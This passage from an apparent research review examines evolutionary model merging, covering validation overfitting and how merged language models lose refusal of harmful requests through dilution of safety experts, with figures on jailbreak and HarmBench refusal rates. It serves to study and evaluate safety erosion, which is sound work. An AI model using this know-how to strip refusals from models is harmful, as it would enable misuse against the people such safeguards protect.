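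Fine-tuning on the same 1,069 problems damaged other skills more than the original search did. The best fine-tuned model reached 43.2% on the maths test, but its average on the nine Japanese tests fell from 60.1 to 55.9. In the worst case, fine-tuning all the parameters of one mathematical expert lowered its average from 56.5 to 37.5. This fits the earlier argument for using few weights, since a search over six numbers can change a model in far fewer ways than training that can alter billions of parameters.

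### Moving from one task to a related one

In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether a merge tuned for one task also improves on a similar one. Their method, GENOME, starts from ten experts, all LoRA modules for the same 2-billion-parameter model. In each round, it averages pairs of models, giving more weight to the one with the higher fitness. It then adds random noise to some parameters, so the final model is not purely a weighted combination of the experts. The models kept for the next round are mostly those that score well. A second version, GENOME+, pools the answers of three models, so it is an ensemble.

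For each of 12 datasets, the search used 200 validation questions, and the final test used about 1,000 others. Published scores are averages over five searches. In the transfer experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran the search on one dataset and then tested the result on another. The table compares GENOME with a simple weighted average, in which each expert's weight is proportional to its own score on the first dataset:

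| Dataset used in the search | GENOME's lead on new questions from it | Second dataset | GENOME's lead there |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.1 points | MMLU | 2.0 points |
| MATH | 2.6 points | GSM8K | 3.8 points |
| EmoryNLP | 2.3 points | MELD | 1.3 points |

GENOME led on all three second datasets, but each closely resembles the first dataset in its pair. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, MATH and GSM8K both contain math problems, and EmoryNLP and MELD both involve identifying the emotion in lines of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. These results therefore test transfer between similar tasks, as did the digit datasets discussed earlier.

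The two-point lead on MMLU is also hard to credit to the search. GENOME was tuned for MMLU-Pro but gained almost nothing on new questions from that dataset, so it is unclear what gain could have carried over to MMLU. Some of the lead may be chance variation between searches, since MMLU-Pro scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points over the five runs.

In a translation experiment, the size of GENOME's apparent gain on new languages depended on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues tested GENOME on 37 languages that the underlying model supports and on a larger set that adds 64 others. GENOME beat the best single expert by 5.9% on the first set and 12.8% on the second, which they interpret as strong generalisation to unseen languages. But the simple weighted average also improved more on the larger set, and GENOME's lead over that average shrank from 1.04 points to 0.59, or from 4.8% to 4.3%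 in relative terms. Most of the apparent extra gain on new languages therefore came from merging in general rather than from the search.

Repeating a search can produce a very different winner. On the reading test DROP, GENOME's average accuracy was 35.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points over five searches. Sampling error from a test of 1,000 questions would be only about 1.5 points, so most of this variation comes from the searches. A CMA-ES search over merge weights may vary less, because GENOME also picks random starting mixtures and adds noise to the parameters. Still, a difference of one or two points between single runs, as in the results of Khalifa and colleagues, is weak evidence.

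Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of validation questions from 20 to 200 while keeping the test questions the same. On MATH, GENOME's average test accuracy was 15.8% with 20 validation questions and 15.7% with 200. They reasonably take this as evidence that their results do not depend on one particular validation set. With 20 questions, though, a single answer changes a score by five points, so the winning model's validation score could be far too high even if its test accuracy stayed the same.

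The result also suggests that precise selection contributed little on MATH, because 20 questions are too few to reliably rank merges that solve about 15% of the problems. Selection did matter on DROP, where GENOME+'s accuracy fell from 47.1% to 38.5% when it kept models at random instead of by score.

### When a gain in one kind of mathematics is a loss in another

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, used the same underlying model, experts from the same ten domains, and again 200 validation questions per dataset. Their method, MERGEvolve, first merges the experts and then improves the result by testing small random changes to all its parameters. They compared it with several other methods, including LoraHub and their own run of the method by Akiba and colleagues. All of them were tuned on GSM8K and then tested on MATH, which has much harder problems:

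| Method | GSM8K (used in the search) | MATH (not used) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single expert for each dataset | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Method of Akiba and colleagues | 39.9% | 12.3% |
| MERGEvolve | 44.0% | 13.3% |
| Model Swarms, a search that moves models through parameter space | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| LoraHub | 50.6% | 12.6% |

Every method did worse on MATH than the best single expert. Model Swarms gained eight points on GSM8K and lost four on MATH. The single expert has a slight advantage because the researchers picked it by its result on MATH, but with about 1,000 test problems, that probably doesn't explain a four-point difference. A developer who tested these merges only on new GSM8K questions would have ranked LoraHub and Model Swarms first and missed the losses on MATH.

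Wang and colleagues suggest that MERGEvolve did best among the searched merges on MATH because GSM8K problems follow templates, which reward shortcuts. They did not test this explanation, but one could do so by rewriting the GSM8K questions so that the templates no longer help and seeing which merges' scores drop the most.

In two further experiments, they searched on DROP and tested on BBH, and searched on MMLU and tested on MMLU-Pro. MERGEvolve scored highest in both tests there, with 38.7% on BBH and 27.2% on MMLU-Pro. Neither result shows much benefit from the search. In another of their experiments, an average of the experts, weighted only by each expert's own score, reached 38.4% on BBH. The same kind of average reached 27.7% on MMLU-Pro, though its weights came from MMLU-Pro itself.

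In the main results of Zhang and colleagues, four baselines have the same scores on BBH as on MGSM, to two decimal places. The tests are unrelated, so one column probably contains copying errors. The main results of Wang and colleagues repeat three of the four pairs and share several other baseline figures with the earlier paper. GENOME's apparent gain of more than 30% over the best single expert on BBH depends on one of these doubtful figures. The shared figures also make the two papers less independent than they look, so agreement between them should not count as a replication.

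MERGEvolve's starting point is also described inconsistently. It is supposed to be a weighted average of the experts, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. But for ten experts, the published formula gives weights that add up to zero, and seven of them are negative. The published scaling coefficient of 0.00001 would also leave the starting point almost identical to the original model. The program may use other values, since removing the merge step greatly lowered the scores, but the paper alone is not enough to tell which merged model produced these results.

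### Validation scores that do not carry over

Khalifa and colleagues published the winning merge's scores on the questions used in the search, while the other three groups reported scores on new questions as their main results. Measuring overfitting directly requires both scores for the same merge. Pintelas and Livieris (2026), in *GeNeX*, study the gap between the two in image classifiers and call it validation overfitting.

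They consider a developer who trains N models and checks each one q times during training on the same validation set, keeping the best version. This produces Nq scores to choose from. If ν* is the lowest true loss among all these versions and L is a measured loss, then

ν* − E[min L] ≤ s·√(2 ln(Nq)),

where s is the scale of the random error in one measurement. For 20 models with 50 checks each, the right-hand side is 3.7s. If the developer skips the checks during training and compares only the 20 finished models, it falls to 2.4s. Choosing when to stop training is thus a search of its own, and the experts in a merge may already carry this bias before anyone looks for merge weights.

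Pintelas and Livieris's derivation shows that the overstatement grows *at most* at this rate, but they say it grows *at least* at this rate, so that a larger search inevitably makes overfitting worse. If all the versions made nearly the same errors on the validation set, extra checks would add very little bias.

The method tries to reduce the number of decisions that depend on validation scores. It trains each network for a fixed, short time without checking it. It then creates new networks by averaging the parameters of two existing ones equally, adding a little noise and briefly training the last layer. A random draw decides which of these enter the pool. The method uses validation data only afterwards, when it groups networks with similar predictions and picks several from each group. It averages the parameters of the picked networks to get one merged model per group. The final product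 is an ensemble that combines the predictions of these merged models.

Pintelas and Livieris report high accuracy and small gaps between validation and test scores on four tasks, which are skin cancer, pneumonia, plant disease and deepfake detection. They deliberately split the data so that the test images differ from the training images, which can lower a classifier's test score even if nobody selected it by its validation score. The gaps therefore do not measure selection bias alone.

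Suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of healthy patients and 30% of ill ones. If half of the patients in the validation set are ill, its error rate there is 20%. If four in five are ill in the test set, its error rate rises to 26%, entirely because the mix of patients changed. As with merges, a plain average of the same networks could serve as a baseline to separate the effect of the patient mix from that of the search.

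## What happens to safety when the search does not measure it

Khalifa et al. and Akiba et al. scored their candidates only on skills such as coding, reasoning and mathematics. They did not score refusal of harmful requests, so refusal is a held-out property of the winning merges, and a merge can lose it without any change in its fitness.

### How a merge loses its refusals

Companies usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, and experts fine-tuned from that model inherit the behaviour. A developer can also add a safety expert, a model fine-tuned specifically to refuse, to the merge. Either way, refusal depends on particular changes to the parameters, which the other experts can dilute or counteract.

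Let r be a direction in parameter space along which a small step makes refusals more likely. The merged model's movement in that direction is

Σ λᵢ (r · τᵢ),

where r · τᵢ is how far expert i moved along r. Suppose a safety expert moved 10 units towards refusal, and four skill experts each moved one unit away from it. With equal weights of 0.2, the merged model moves only 1.2 units towards refusal. Dilution takes away 8 of the original 10 units, and the opposing changes take another 0.8. Real refusal rates don't follow such a simple sum, but it shows how refusal can weaken even though the safety expert is still in the merge.

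A search whose fitness function measures only skills does not select against this. In a linear merge, the search can make the problem worse. The weights must sum to 1, so any weight on the safety expert leaves less for the skill experts. If more weight on the skill experts improves the score, the search will push the safety expert's weight towards zero. At zero, with 0.25 for each skill expert, the merged model in the example is one unit further from refusal than the model it started from.

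The length of a task vector matters as well as its weight. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of a chat model with 1 billion parameters. One copy learned to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They merged the two with equal weights, first with about 262,000 training examples for the refusal expert and 9,000 for the classifier, then with 9,000 for each:

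| Model | Classification accuracy: 262,000 examples | Jailbreaks refused: 262,000 examples | Classification accuracy: 9,000 examples | Jailbreaks refused: 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 77.0% | 0.8% | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Refusal expert alone | 0.8% | 88.0% | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

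With the larger dataset, the refusal expert's task vector was four to five times as long as the classifier's in every layer. The two vectors were almost at right angles, so neither opposed the other. The linear merge halved the refusal expert's changes, but this lowered the refusal rate by only seven points. Dilution therefore does little harm when the safety expert has changed the model enough. However, the merges also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original chat model.

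With equal amounts of data, refusal fell much further. DARE with TIES refused 29.2% of jailbreaks, about the same as the original model's 28.7%. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the refusal expert trained on less data is also weaker on its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task vector's length. In these runs, the merges with higher classification accuracy refused fewer jailbreaks. A search that measured only classification accuracy would have picked DARE with TIES, which refused the fewest. It would have gained little, since guessing among four levels is right 25% of the time.

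### One unsafe expert

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* that merging an unsafe model with safe ones by standard methods can produce an unsafe model. They judged safety by giving the merged model fixed prompts and having a classifier rate its replies. Their remedy was to include safety data when setting the merge weights.

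Later work suggests that the bad model may be an ordinary skill expert. According to *SafeMERGE*, fine-tuning can erode a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Farn, Su and colleagues, in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, also describe a loss of safety after fine-tuning for everyday tasks. A mathematics expert trained only on harmless data may therefore bring weakened refusals into the merge. A developer who picks experts by their skill scores won't notice this, so it makes sense to test each expert's safety before merging.

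An unsafe expert doesn't reduce safety equally in every merge. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that, on fixed prompts, a mathematical skill made only the most weakly aligned of three chat models more compliant, while an expert without refusals made all three more compliant.

In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues started with technical expert models that lacked safety training or had lost its effects. Mixing in the parameter changes from a safety-trained model made these experts safer and preserved their usefulness. This is compatible with the finding of Hammoud and colleagues, because a mixture of a safe and an unsafe model can be safer than one and less safe than the other. Whether merging improves safety therefore depends on which model is the baseline, and the two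 groups used opposite baselines.

Some safety losses are also easy to miss in a refusal rate. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes plain merges whose replies begin with a refusal but then give general strategies or parts of a harmful procedure. A held-out safety test should therefore score the whole reply.

### A greedy soup chosen for accuracy

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, July 2026) reports refusal rates for merges that include a safety expert. Kozodoi and colleagues used Qwen 3.5, an open language model, at 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. For each size, they trained five experts as LoRA modules, one each for mathematics, coding, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety. The design follows *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for merging experts in these five domains.

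Kozodoi and colleagues saved every expert at eight points in its training. The standard point is where its validation loss was lowest, and the others range from a quarter of that training to five times as much. At each point they merged the five experts in five ways and measured how many HarmBench requests the result refused. In the table, the first three columns of figures are averages over the eight points:

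| Method | Refusal rate: 0.8 billion | Refusal rate: 2 billion | Refusal rate: 4 billion | Highest single result at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 5.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% | 25.5% |
| Greedy soup | 5.1% | 8.4% | 19.4% | 23.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 6.8% | 23.4% | 45.3% | 50.0% |
| TIES | 20.1% | 28.4% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| DARE with TIES | 21.1% | 38.2% | 54.6% | 61.5% |

At 4 billion parameters, the greedy soup, which keeps only experts that improve its validation score, refused at most 23.0% of requests, while the best TIES merge refused 68.5%. The TIES figure may be slightly too high because it is the best of eight results, but even the worst TIES merge of this size refused 51.0%.

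The soup refused as few requests as plain averaging, which never drops an expert. At 2 billion parameters, the two methods differed by at most 1.5 points at every stage of training. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the soup did badly because its score measured accuracy, so the selection may have dropped the safety expert whenever that expert lowered accuracy. This could well happen, but it would not explain why plain averaging did just as badly.

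The soup left out at least one expert in some cases. If it had always kept all five with equal weights, it would have matched the plain average exactly, but the two scored differently. At 4 billion parameters and the standard amount of training, the soup solved 65.4% of the mathematics problems and the plain average solved 45.6%. In the same setting, the soup refused 23.0% of requests and the plain average refused 25.5%. The published refusal rates are all multiples of half a point, which fits a test of 200 requests, and a gap of 2.5 points on a test that size could easily be chance.

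If the soup dropped the safety expert, these figures mean that including it at a weight of one fifth adds almost nothing to the refusal rate. If the soup kept it, its weight was at least a quarter, and refusal still didn't rise. The soup may have dropped the safety expert, but dilution among five experts is enough to explain the low refusal rate.

The TIES results fit this explanation. Where only the safety expert changes a parameter, say by 0.5, plain averaging over five experts reduces the change to 0.1. TIES averages only the experts whose changes survive trimming and have the chosen sign, so it can keep the full 0.5. This doesn't prove that dilution is the cause, because Kozodoi and colleagues give no refusal rates for the original models or for the safety experts alone. They also don't list the experts in each soup, and they built the soups only once. Merging only the four skill experts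 would show directly how much the safety expert contributes.

A high refusal rate on HarmBench can partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. He and colleagues therefore include XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, in their benchmark. Kozodoi and colleagues report only HarmBench for safety, so the TIES merges may also have refused harmless requests more often.

Their accuracy figures show how little a skill score reveals about refusal. With the standard amount of training, these pairs of merges had almost the same average accuracy on the four skills:

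| Model size | Method | Average accuracy | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | Task arithmetic | 28.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.8 billion | TIES | 28.6% | 20.0% |
| 2 billion | Greedy soup | 36.6% | 12.5% |
| 2 billion | TIES | 36.5% | 36.0% |

A developer who chose among the five methods by accuracy at this point would pick task arithmetic at every size. Compared with the method that refused most, task arithmetic had a refusal rate 11 points lower at 0.8 billion parameters, 7.5 points lower at 2 billion and 11.5 points lower at 4 billion.

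Choosing the training time has similar risks. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend training experts for longer before a TIES merge, and they argue that what helps accuracy also strengthens safety. This holds at 4 billion parameters, where TIES merges were most accurate with three to five times the standard training and also refused the most requests in that range. At 2 billion, they were most accurate with two to three times the standard training, but their refusal rate fell from 36.0% with standard training to 20.5% and then 16.5% over that range. A developer who chose the training time by accuracy would have lost about half of the refusals.

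### Merging a chat model with its base

A merge can also weaken safety training when there is only one weight to choose. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with the base models they were made from. A base model has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in following instructions or refusing requests. Instruction tuning makes models far too confident in their answers, and the merge was meant to correct this. The weight of the instruction-tuned model is λ, and in a linear merge the base model gets 1 − λ.

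Hu and colleagues mostly used a close relative of the linear merge called SLERP, which moves along an arc instead of a straight line. For safety, they ran two tests at nine values of λ. ToxiGen concerns hateful statements about groups of people, and a higher score is safer. WMDP consists of questions about hazardous knowledge, and a lower score is safer. These are some of the results for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B:

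| λ | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The WMDP scores hardly changed, but the ToxiGen scores fell sharply. If Gemma's ToxiGen score changed in proportion to λ, it would be about 82 at λ = 0.9. It was 58.2, so giving the base model a tenth of the weight removed about two thirds of the gain from instruction tuning. The same weight removed all of Qwen's gain.

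Skill scores did not reveal this. If the safety tests used Hu and colleagues' main merging method, the Gemma merge at λ = 0.9 averaged 53.6% on five tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, against 53.9% for the instruction-tuned model. A search that maximized only the MMLU-Pro score would have chosen λ = 0.4, where accuracy was 44.3% instead of 39.8%. The ToxiGen score at that setting was 43.3, almost the same as the base model's.

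These tests provide little evidence about refusal, however. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generated toxicity, but in the standard version in their evaluation software, the model only judges whether given statements are hateful. Gemma's score barely moved from 43.2 between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, which would be consistent with a model giving nearly every statement the same answer. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to measure what a model knows. A model can know the answers and still refuse to help, so it could stop refusing many requests while its WMDP score stayed flat.

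Hu and colleagues call the base model a "safety floor", arguing that a merge of a base model and its instruction-tuned version is inherently at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. Their own results contradict this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on ToxiGen, at 57.8 to 59.3 compared with 60.3, and all nine Gemma merges scored higher on WMDP than both of the models they came from. The gaps are small, at most 2.6 points, and neighbouring merges are too similar to count as nine independent results. But the claim covers every such merge, and nothing in the arithmetic of merging guarantees it. The paper's main finding is that a merge can be more accurate than both of its parents, and this can happen with hazardous knowledge as well as ordinary knowledge.

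A merge can also be more useful than the base model to someone with harmful aims. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the Gemma base model scored 19.4% and the merge at λ = 0.9 scored 76.2%. If that merge had lost its refusals, it would carry out harmful instructions much more reliably than the base model.

Publishing a merge may add little to what people could already do, since anyone who can download both models can merge them in minutes. But when a company replaces its instruction-tuned model with a merge, the instruction-tuned model is the right baseline, because the company's users had a model that refused harmful requests. On ToxiGen, every merge was more than 23 points worse than that baseline. Hu and colleagues themselves warn that any merge chosen for accuracy and calibration needs thorough safety testing before use.

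## Whether safety selected by search holds on unseen tests

A search that measures only skills can't detect a loss of refusals, but a developer can add safety scores to the fitness function. Selection bias then applies to safety too, so the winner will tend to look safer on the search set than it is. How much of that safety carries over to a new test depends on how closely the test resembles those used in the search. New questions from the same datasets are the most similar, followed by other safety benchmarks, tests of other safety properties, and adaptive tests.

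### New questions from the same datasets

*EvoGM* provides the most direct evidence because it reports both validation and test scores for merges that a search chose by their safety scores. The merges combine ten experts fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The search trains small networks on the merge weights it has already tried, then uses one of these networks to move its current merge weights towards the best ones. Halfway through, the best merges replace the original experts. The result is still a merged model in the strict sense, because a weighted sum of merges is also a weighted sum of the original task vectors.

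Two of the eight datasets concern safety in a broad sense. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and AbstainQA tests whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Neither measures refusal of harmful requests. In the main experiment, for each dataset, a separate search used 200 validation questions to choose the weights. The test used other questions from the same datasets, 617 for TruthfulQA and 1,000 for AbstainQA.

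The table compares EvoGM with three other searches, all run by the same researchers. PSO-Merging, like Model Swarms, moves a group of models through parameter space towards those that score well.

| Model | Search? | TruthfulQA: validation | TruthfulQA: test | AbstainQA: validation | AbstainQA: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | no | 46.0% | 42.5% | 18.5% | 10.1% |
| Task arithmetic | no | 46.5% | 38.9% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
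| TIES | no | 49.5% | 41.6% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| DARE | no | 45.5% | 39.5% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| CMA-ES | yes | 53.0% | 42.8% | 17.0% | 7.5% |
| PSO-Merging | yes | 52.5% | 42.1% | 26.0% | 14.7% |
| Model Swarms | yes | 49.5% | 39.2% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| EvoGM | yes | 54.0% | 44.1% | 23.0% | 12.1% |

On TruthfulQA, all four searched models scored about ten points lower on the test than on validation. The test questions were probably harder, since the original model also fell by 3.5 points and the three unsearched merges by 6.0 to 7.9. Compared with those merges, the searched models lost a further two to four points. That is about what selection bias would produce. EvoGM's usual schedule tests 160 candidates, and if all of them were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the winner's score on 200 questions would be about three points too high. (The table omits the plain average of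 the experts. Its score fell by 18 points, far more than sampling error can explain and unlike any other model's.)

The searched models lost most or all of their lead over the original model between the validation questions and the test. On TruthfulQA, EvoGM's lead fell from 8.0 points to 1.6, and Model Swarms went from 3.5 points ahead to 3.3 behind. On AbstainQA, both led by 4.5 points on validation, but on the test EvoGM led by 2.0 and Model Swarms was 0.6 behind.

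These figures come from one search per method. Over four repeat runs on other hardware, EvoGM averaged 43.4% on the TruthfulQA test and Model Swarms averaged 43.0%. Both averaged 13.3% on AbstainQA. The standard deviations were between 1.5 and 2.7 points, so Model Swarms' poor results in the table were probably partly bad luck. The averages are less than a point above the original model's score in the table on TruthfulQA and about three points above it on AbstainQA.

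Merging helped a larger model more. With ten experts based on Qwen3-8B, EvoGM scored 61.4% on the TruthfulQA test and Model Swarms scored 63.7%, compared with 56.1% for the original model. On AbstainQA they scored 39.4% and 38.1%, compared with 30.8%. These gains carried over to new questions, but the best single expert for each dataset scored 63.0% and 40.0%, so merging added little over choosing one expert.

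The researchers also searched for one merged model that would do well on all eight datasets. The selected model scored 39.7% on the TruthfulQA test, 2.8 points below the original model, although TruthfulQA counted towards its fitness. It was half a point below the original on the TruthfulQA validation questions, but gains on other datasets outweighed this loss in the fitness score. On AbstainQA, the selected model was two points below the original on validation but 2.9 points above it on the test.

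The published average for this model, 38.0%, is also too high because it combines validation scores with test scores. The eight test scores alone average 35.5%, which is a better estimate of how the model does on new questions. EvoGM still leads the other searches when only test scores are counted.

### Other safety benchmarks

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is to set the merge weights using synthetic safety data. It concerns harmful requests, so it is closer to the safety question most developers have. In *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe this remedy as treating safety as one more skill to optimise. The optimisation has to be repeated for each new merge.

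The static test that Hammoud and colleagues used measures safety beyond the tuning data only to the extent that its prompts differ from the synthetic ones. If both consist mainly of blunt requests for dangerous instructions, a good result is little evidence of safety on requests in another style. Roy and colleagues similarly object that the remedy depends on what the synthetic data cover.

*SafeMERGE* presents a method with far fewer settings to tune. It starts with a chat model that has lost some of its refusals through fine-tuning, and merges it with a second copy fine-tuned on safety examples. Only some layers are affected. For each layer, let V be the chat model's parameters minus those of its base model, which serves as a rough guide to the direction of safety training. If ΔW is the change from fine-tuning for the task, the method computes

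ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖.

A low ρ means the fine-tuning moved the layer away from the safety direction. If ρ is below a threshold τ, the method replaces ΔW with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, where ΔW_safe is the change in the safety-tuned copy. It leaves the other layers unchanged.

The researchers tested four chat models, each fine-tuned once for mathematics and once for medical questions. A classifier judged the replies to two lists of harmful requests, DirectHarm and HexPhi. Averaged over the eight combinations, the shares of unsafe replies were:

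| Model | DirectHarm | HexPhi |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuned for the task | 23.2% | 14.3% |
| SafeInstruct, which adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| SafeMERGE | 8.9% | 6.9% |

DirectHarm was probably used in tuning. *SafeMERGE* plots mathematics accuracy against the DirectHarm score for different thresholds and identifies 0.65 as the best for one model. HexPhi is a better candidate for a held-out test, but it may also have influenced the selection. The researchers trained several safety-tuned copies on 100 to 2,500 examples and kept the one with the lowest harmfulness, and their harmfulness score is based on both DirectHarm and HexPhi.

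SafeMERGE's rate of unsafe replies was 3.1 points lower than SafeInstruct's on DirectHarm and 1.3 points lower on HexPhi. Some fitting to DirectHarm could explain the smaller gap on HexPhi, but so could HexPhi's lower rates, which leave less room for improvement. SafeMERGE produced 25% fewer unsafe replies than SafeInstruct on DirectHarm and 15% fewer on HexPhi. Large overfitting is unlikely because only a threshold and a weight were tuned, and the best thresholds were similar across models, between 0.65 and 0.75. The researchers also rescored the replies with a second classifier and found the same trends, so the improvement does not depend on one classifier.

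SafeMERGE did not restore Llama-2's original level of safety after either kind of fine-tuning, one exception that is not visible in the averages. On HexPhi, the original model gave unsafe replies to 2.0% of requests, and the repaired versions to 5.7% and 4.3%.

### An average that hides a loss

Safety benchmarks measure different things, so a merge can improve on most of them and get worse on one. *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (Tung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair method called SigMerge on 21 existing merges. These came from seven merging methods and three pools of five experts, with a safety expert in each pool.

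SigMerge first uses 100 questions in each of the five domains to measure how far a merge falls short of the best expert. It then adds parts of the experts' task vectors back to the merge, giving more space to domains with larger shortfalls. Safety scores therefore guide the repair, but SigMerge does not search for a merge by comparing candidates on those scores. The final scores come from other questions in the same benchmarks.

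The safety score is the average of four benchmarks, and it rose in all 21 merges:

| Expert pool | Average safety score before | Average safety score after | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.5% | 46.7% | 2.1 points | 8.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.2% | 87.2% | 6.0 points | 11.5 points |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 70.6% | 86.7% | 14.6 points | 18.5 points |

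Scores on two of the four benchmarks, WildGuardTest and HarmBench, also improved in every merge. Scores on XSTest, which includes a check for needless refusals, improved in 20 merges and stayed the same in one. But scores on DoAnythingNow, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, fell in six merges. A developer who saw only the average would have missed these falls, because changes of +6, +6, +4 and −8 points, for example, average to a gain of two points. Some of the six falls may be due to chance, since the test used only 240 of these prompts.

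Tung and colleagues chose SigMerge's three constants on the Llama-3.2-3B pool, where these values beat all nine alternatives on the overall score. On a merge from the Llama-3.1-8B pool, five of the nine alternatives did better than the chosen values, which is a common sign of selection. The safety gains do not depend on this selection, because they were larger in the two pools not used to choose the constants.

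Tung and colleagues also ran MERGE³, the search that scores candidates on a small set of questions, with the same experts. It combined performance across tasks into one fitness score. On the Gemma pool, none of the five rival methods, including MERGE³, raised the safety average by more than 0.23 points over a plain average of the experts. The SigMerge model with the highest overall score in that pool scored 15.1 points higher on safety than the best rival. Including safety in a combined fitness score may therefore improve safety little if the search can raise the score more through other tasks.

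### Refusing harmless requests

Even on XSTest, an overall score can hide needless refusals, so the benchmark's 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones need separate scores. Suppose a model answers 90% of the harmless prompts and refuses 60% of the harmful ones. It handles 345 of the 450 prompts correctly, or 76.7%. If a new merge answers 80% of the harmless prompts and refuses 90% of the harmful ones, the overall score rises to 84.4% even though needless refusals double.

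Choudhary and colleagues did report both kinds of refusal for their merges of a refusal expert and a medical harm classifier. They gave the experts equal weights and did not search, so these merges were only tested for safety. With the large refusal dataset, the results were:

| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 28.7% | 7.1% |
| Refusal expert | 88.0% | 26.2% |
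| Linear merge | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 25.7% |
| DARE with TIES | 85.3% | 27.1% |

A search that rewarded only refusing jailbreaks would choose DARE with TIES from these three merges. Compared with the linear merge, it refuses four more of every hundred jailbreaks, but also eight more of every hundred harmless prompts. Which merge is better depends on how the developer weighs answering jailbreaks against refusing harmless prompts, and a fitness function that leaves out one of these errors gives it no weight.

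With the smaller refusal dataset, DARE with TIES refused only 7.6% of harmless prompts, close to the original model's rate, but it also refused barely more jailbreaks than the original. A low rate of needless refusal is therefore no better as a single measure than a high refusal rate.

### Refusing harm without recognising it

In the same experiment, published in July 2026, the merges with the large refusal dataset preserved refusal but not the ability to grade harm. The classifier's accuracy fell from 77.0% to at most 12.9%. A safety test that counted only refusals would not have detected this loss.

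Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the refusal expert's much longer task vector. Where the two experts changed a parameter in opposite directions, the refusal expert's change was larger in 73.5% of cases, so TIES removed much of what the classifier had learned.

The merges may have forgotten less than their accuracy suggests. The TIES merge scored 0.6%, far below chance, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid level. The original chat model scored only 0.3%, though it presumably had some idea of which medical requests are harmful. Part of the loss may therefore come from failing to answer in the required form. Asking the merged models which of two prompts is more harmful would help separate forgetting from formatting errors.

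AlignMerge, the method in Roy and colleagues' paper, approaches safety from the side of recognition. It uses a measure called the Alignment Quality Index, or AQI, which depends on how clearly a model's internal activations separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. AlignMerge looks for a merged model that minimises the sum of three terms:

- its distance from the experts;
- its movement in directions that affect safety;
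- a penalty if its AQI falls below a chosen minimum.

Both the distance and the movement give more weight to sensitive directions. In the paper's simplified example of a distance, a step in one direction counts nine times as much as an equal step in the other. The AQI penalty is zero as long as the index stays above the minimum. If a developer sets the minimum at 90% of the original model's AQI, the merged model's AQI can be up to a tenth lower than the original's without any penalty from this term.

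Roy and colleagues report that AlignMerge improved AQI, toxicity scores and a language-model judge's ratings across five model families. AQI was part of what the method optimised, so the AQI result is not held-out evidence. Neither is their finding that the merge moves further in safety-relevant directions when they remove the term that penalises such movement. Toxicity and the judge's ratings are more informative because they are not in the objective. They also measure what the model writes, which matters because a model could separate safe from unsafe prompts perfectly in its activations and still comply with both.

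### Adaptive tests

All the safety tests so far used fixed questions. In August 2026, Ma and colleagues compared static and adaptive tests on merged models. They merged each of three chat models separately with each of two experts, using four merging methods and five merge weights, for a total of 120 merges. One expert was trained in mathematics, and the other was an "uncensored" version of the chat model, with its refusals removed.

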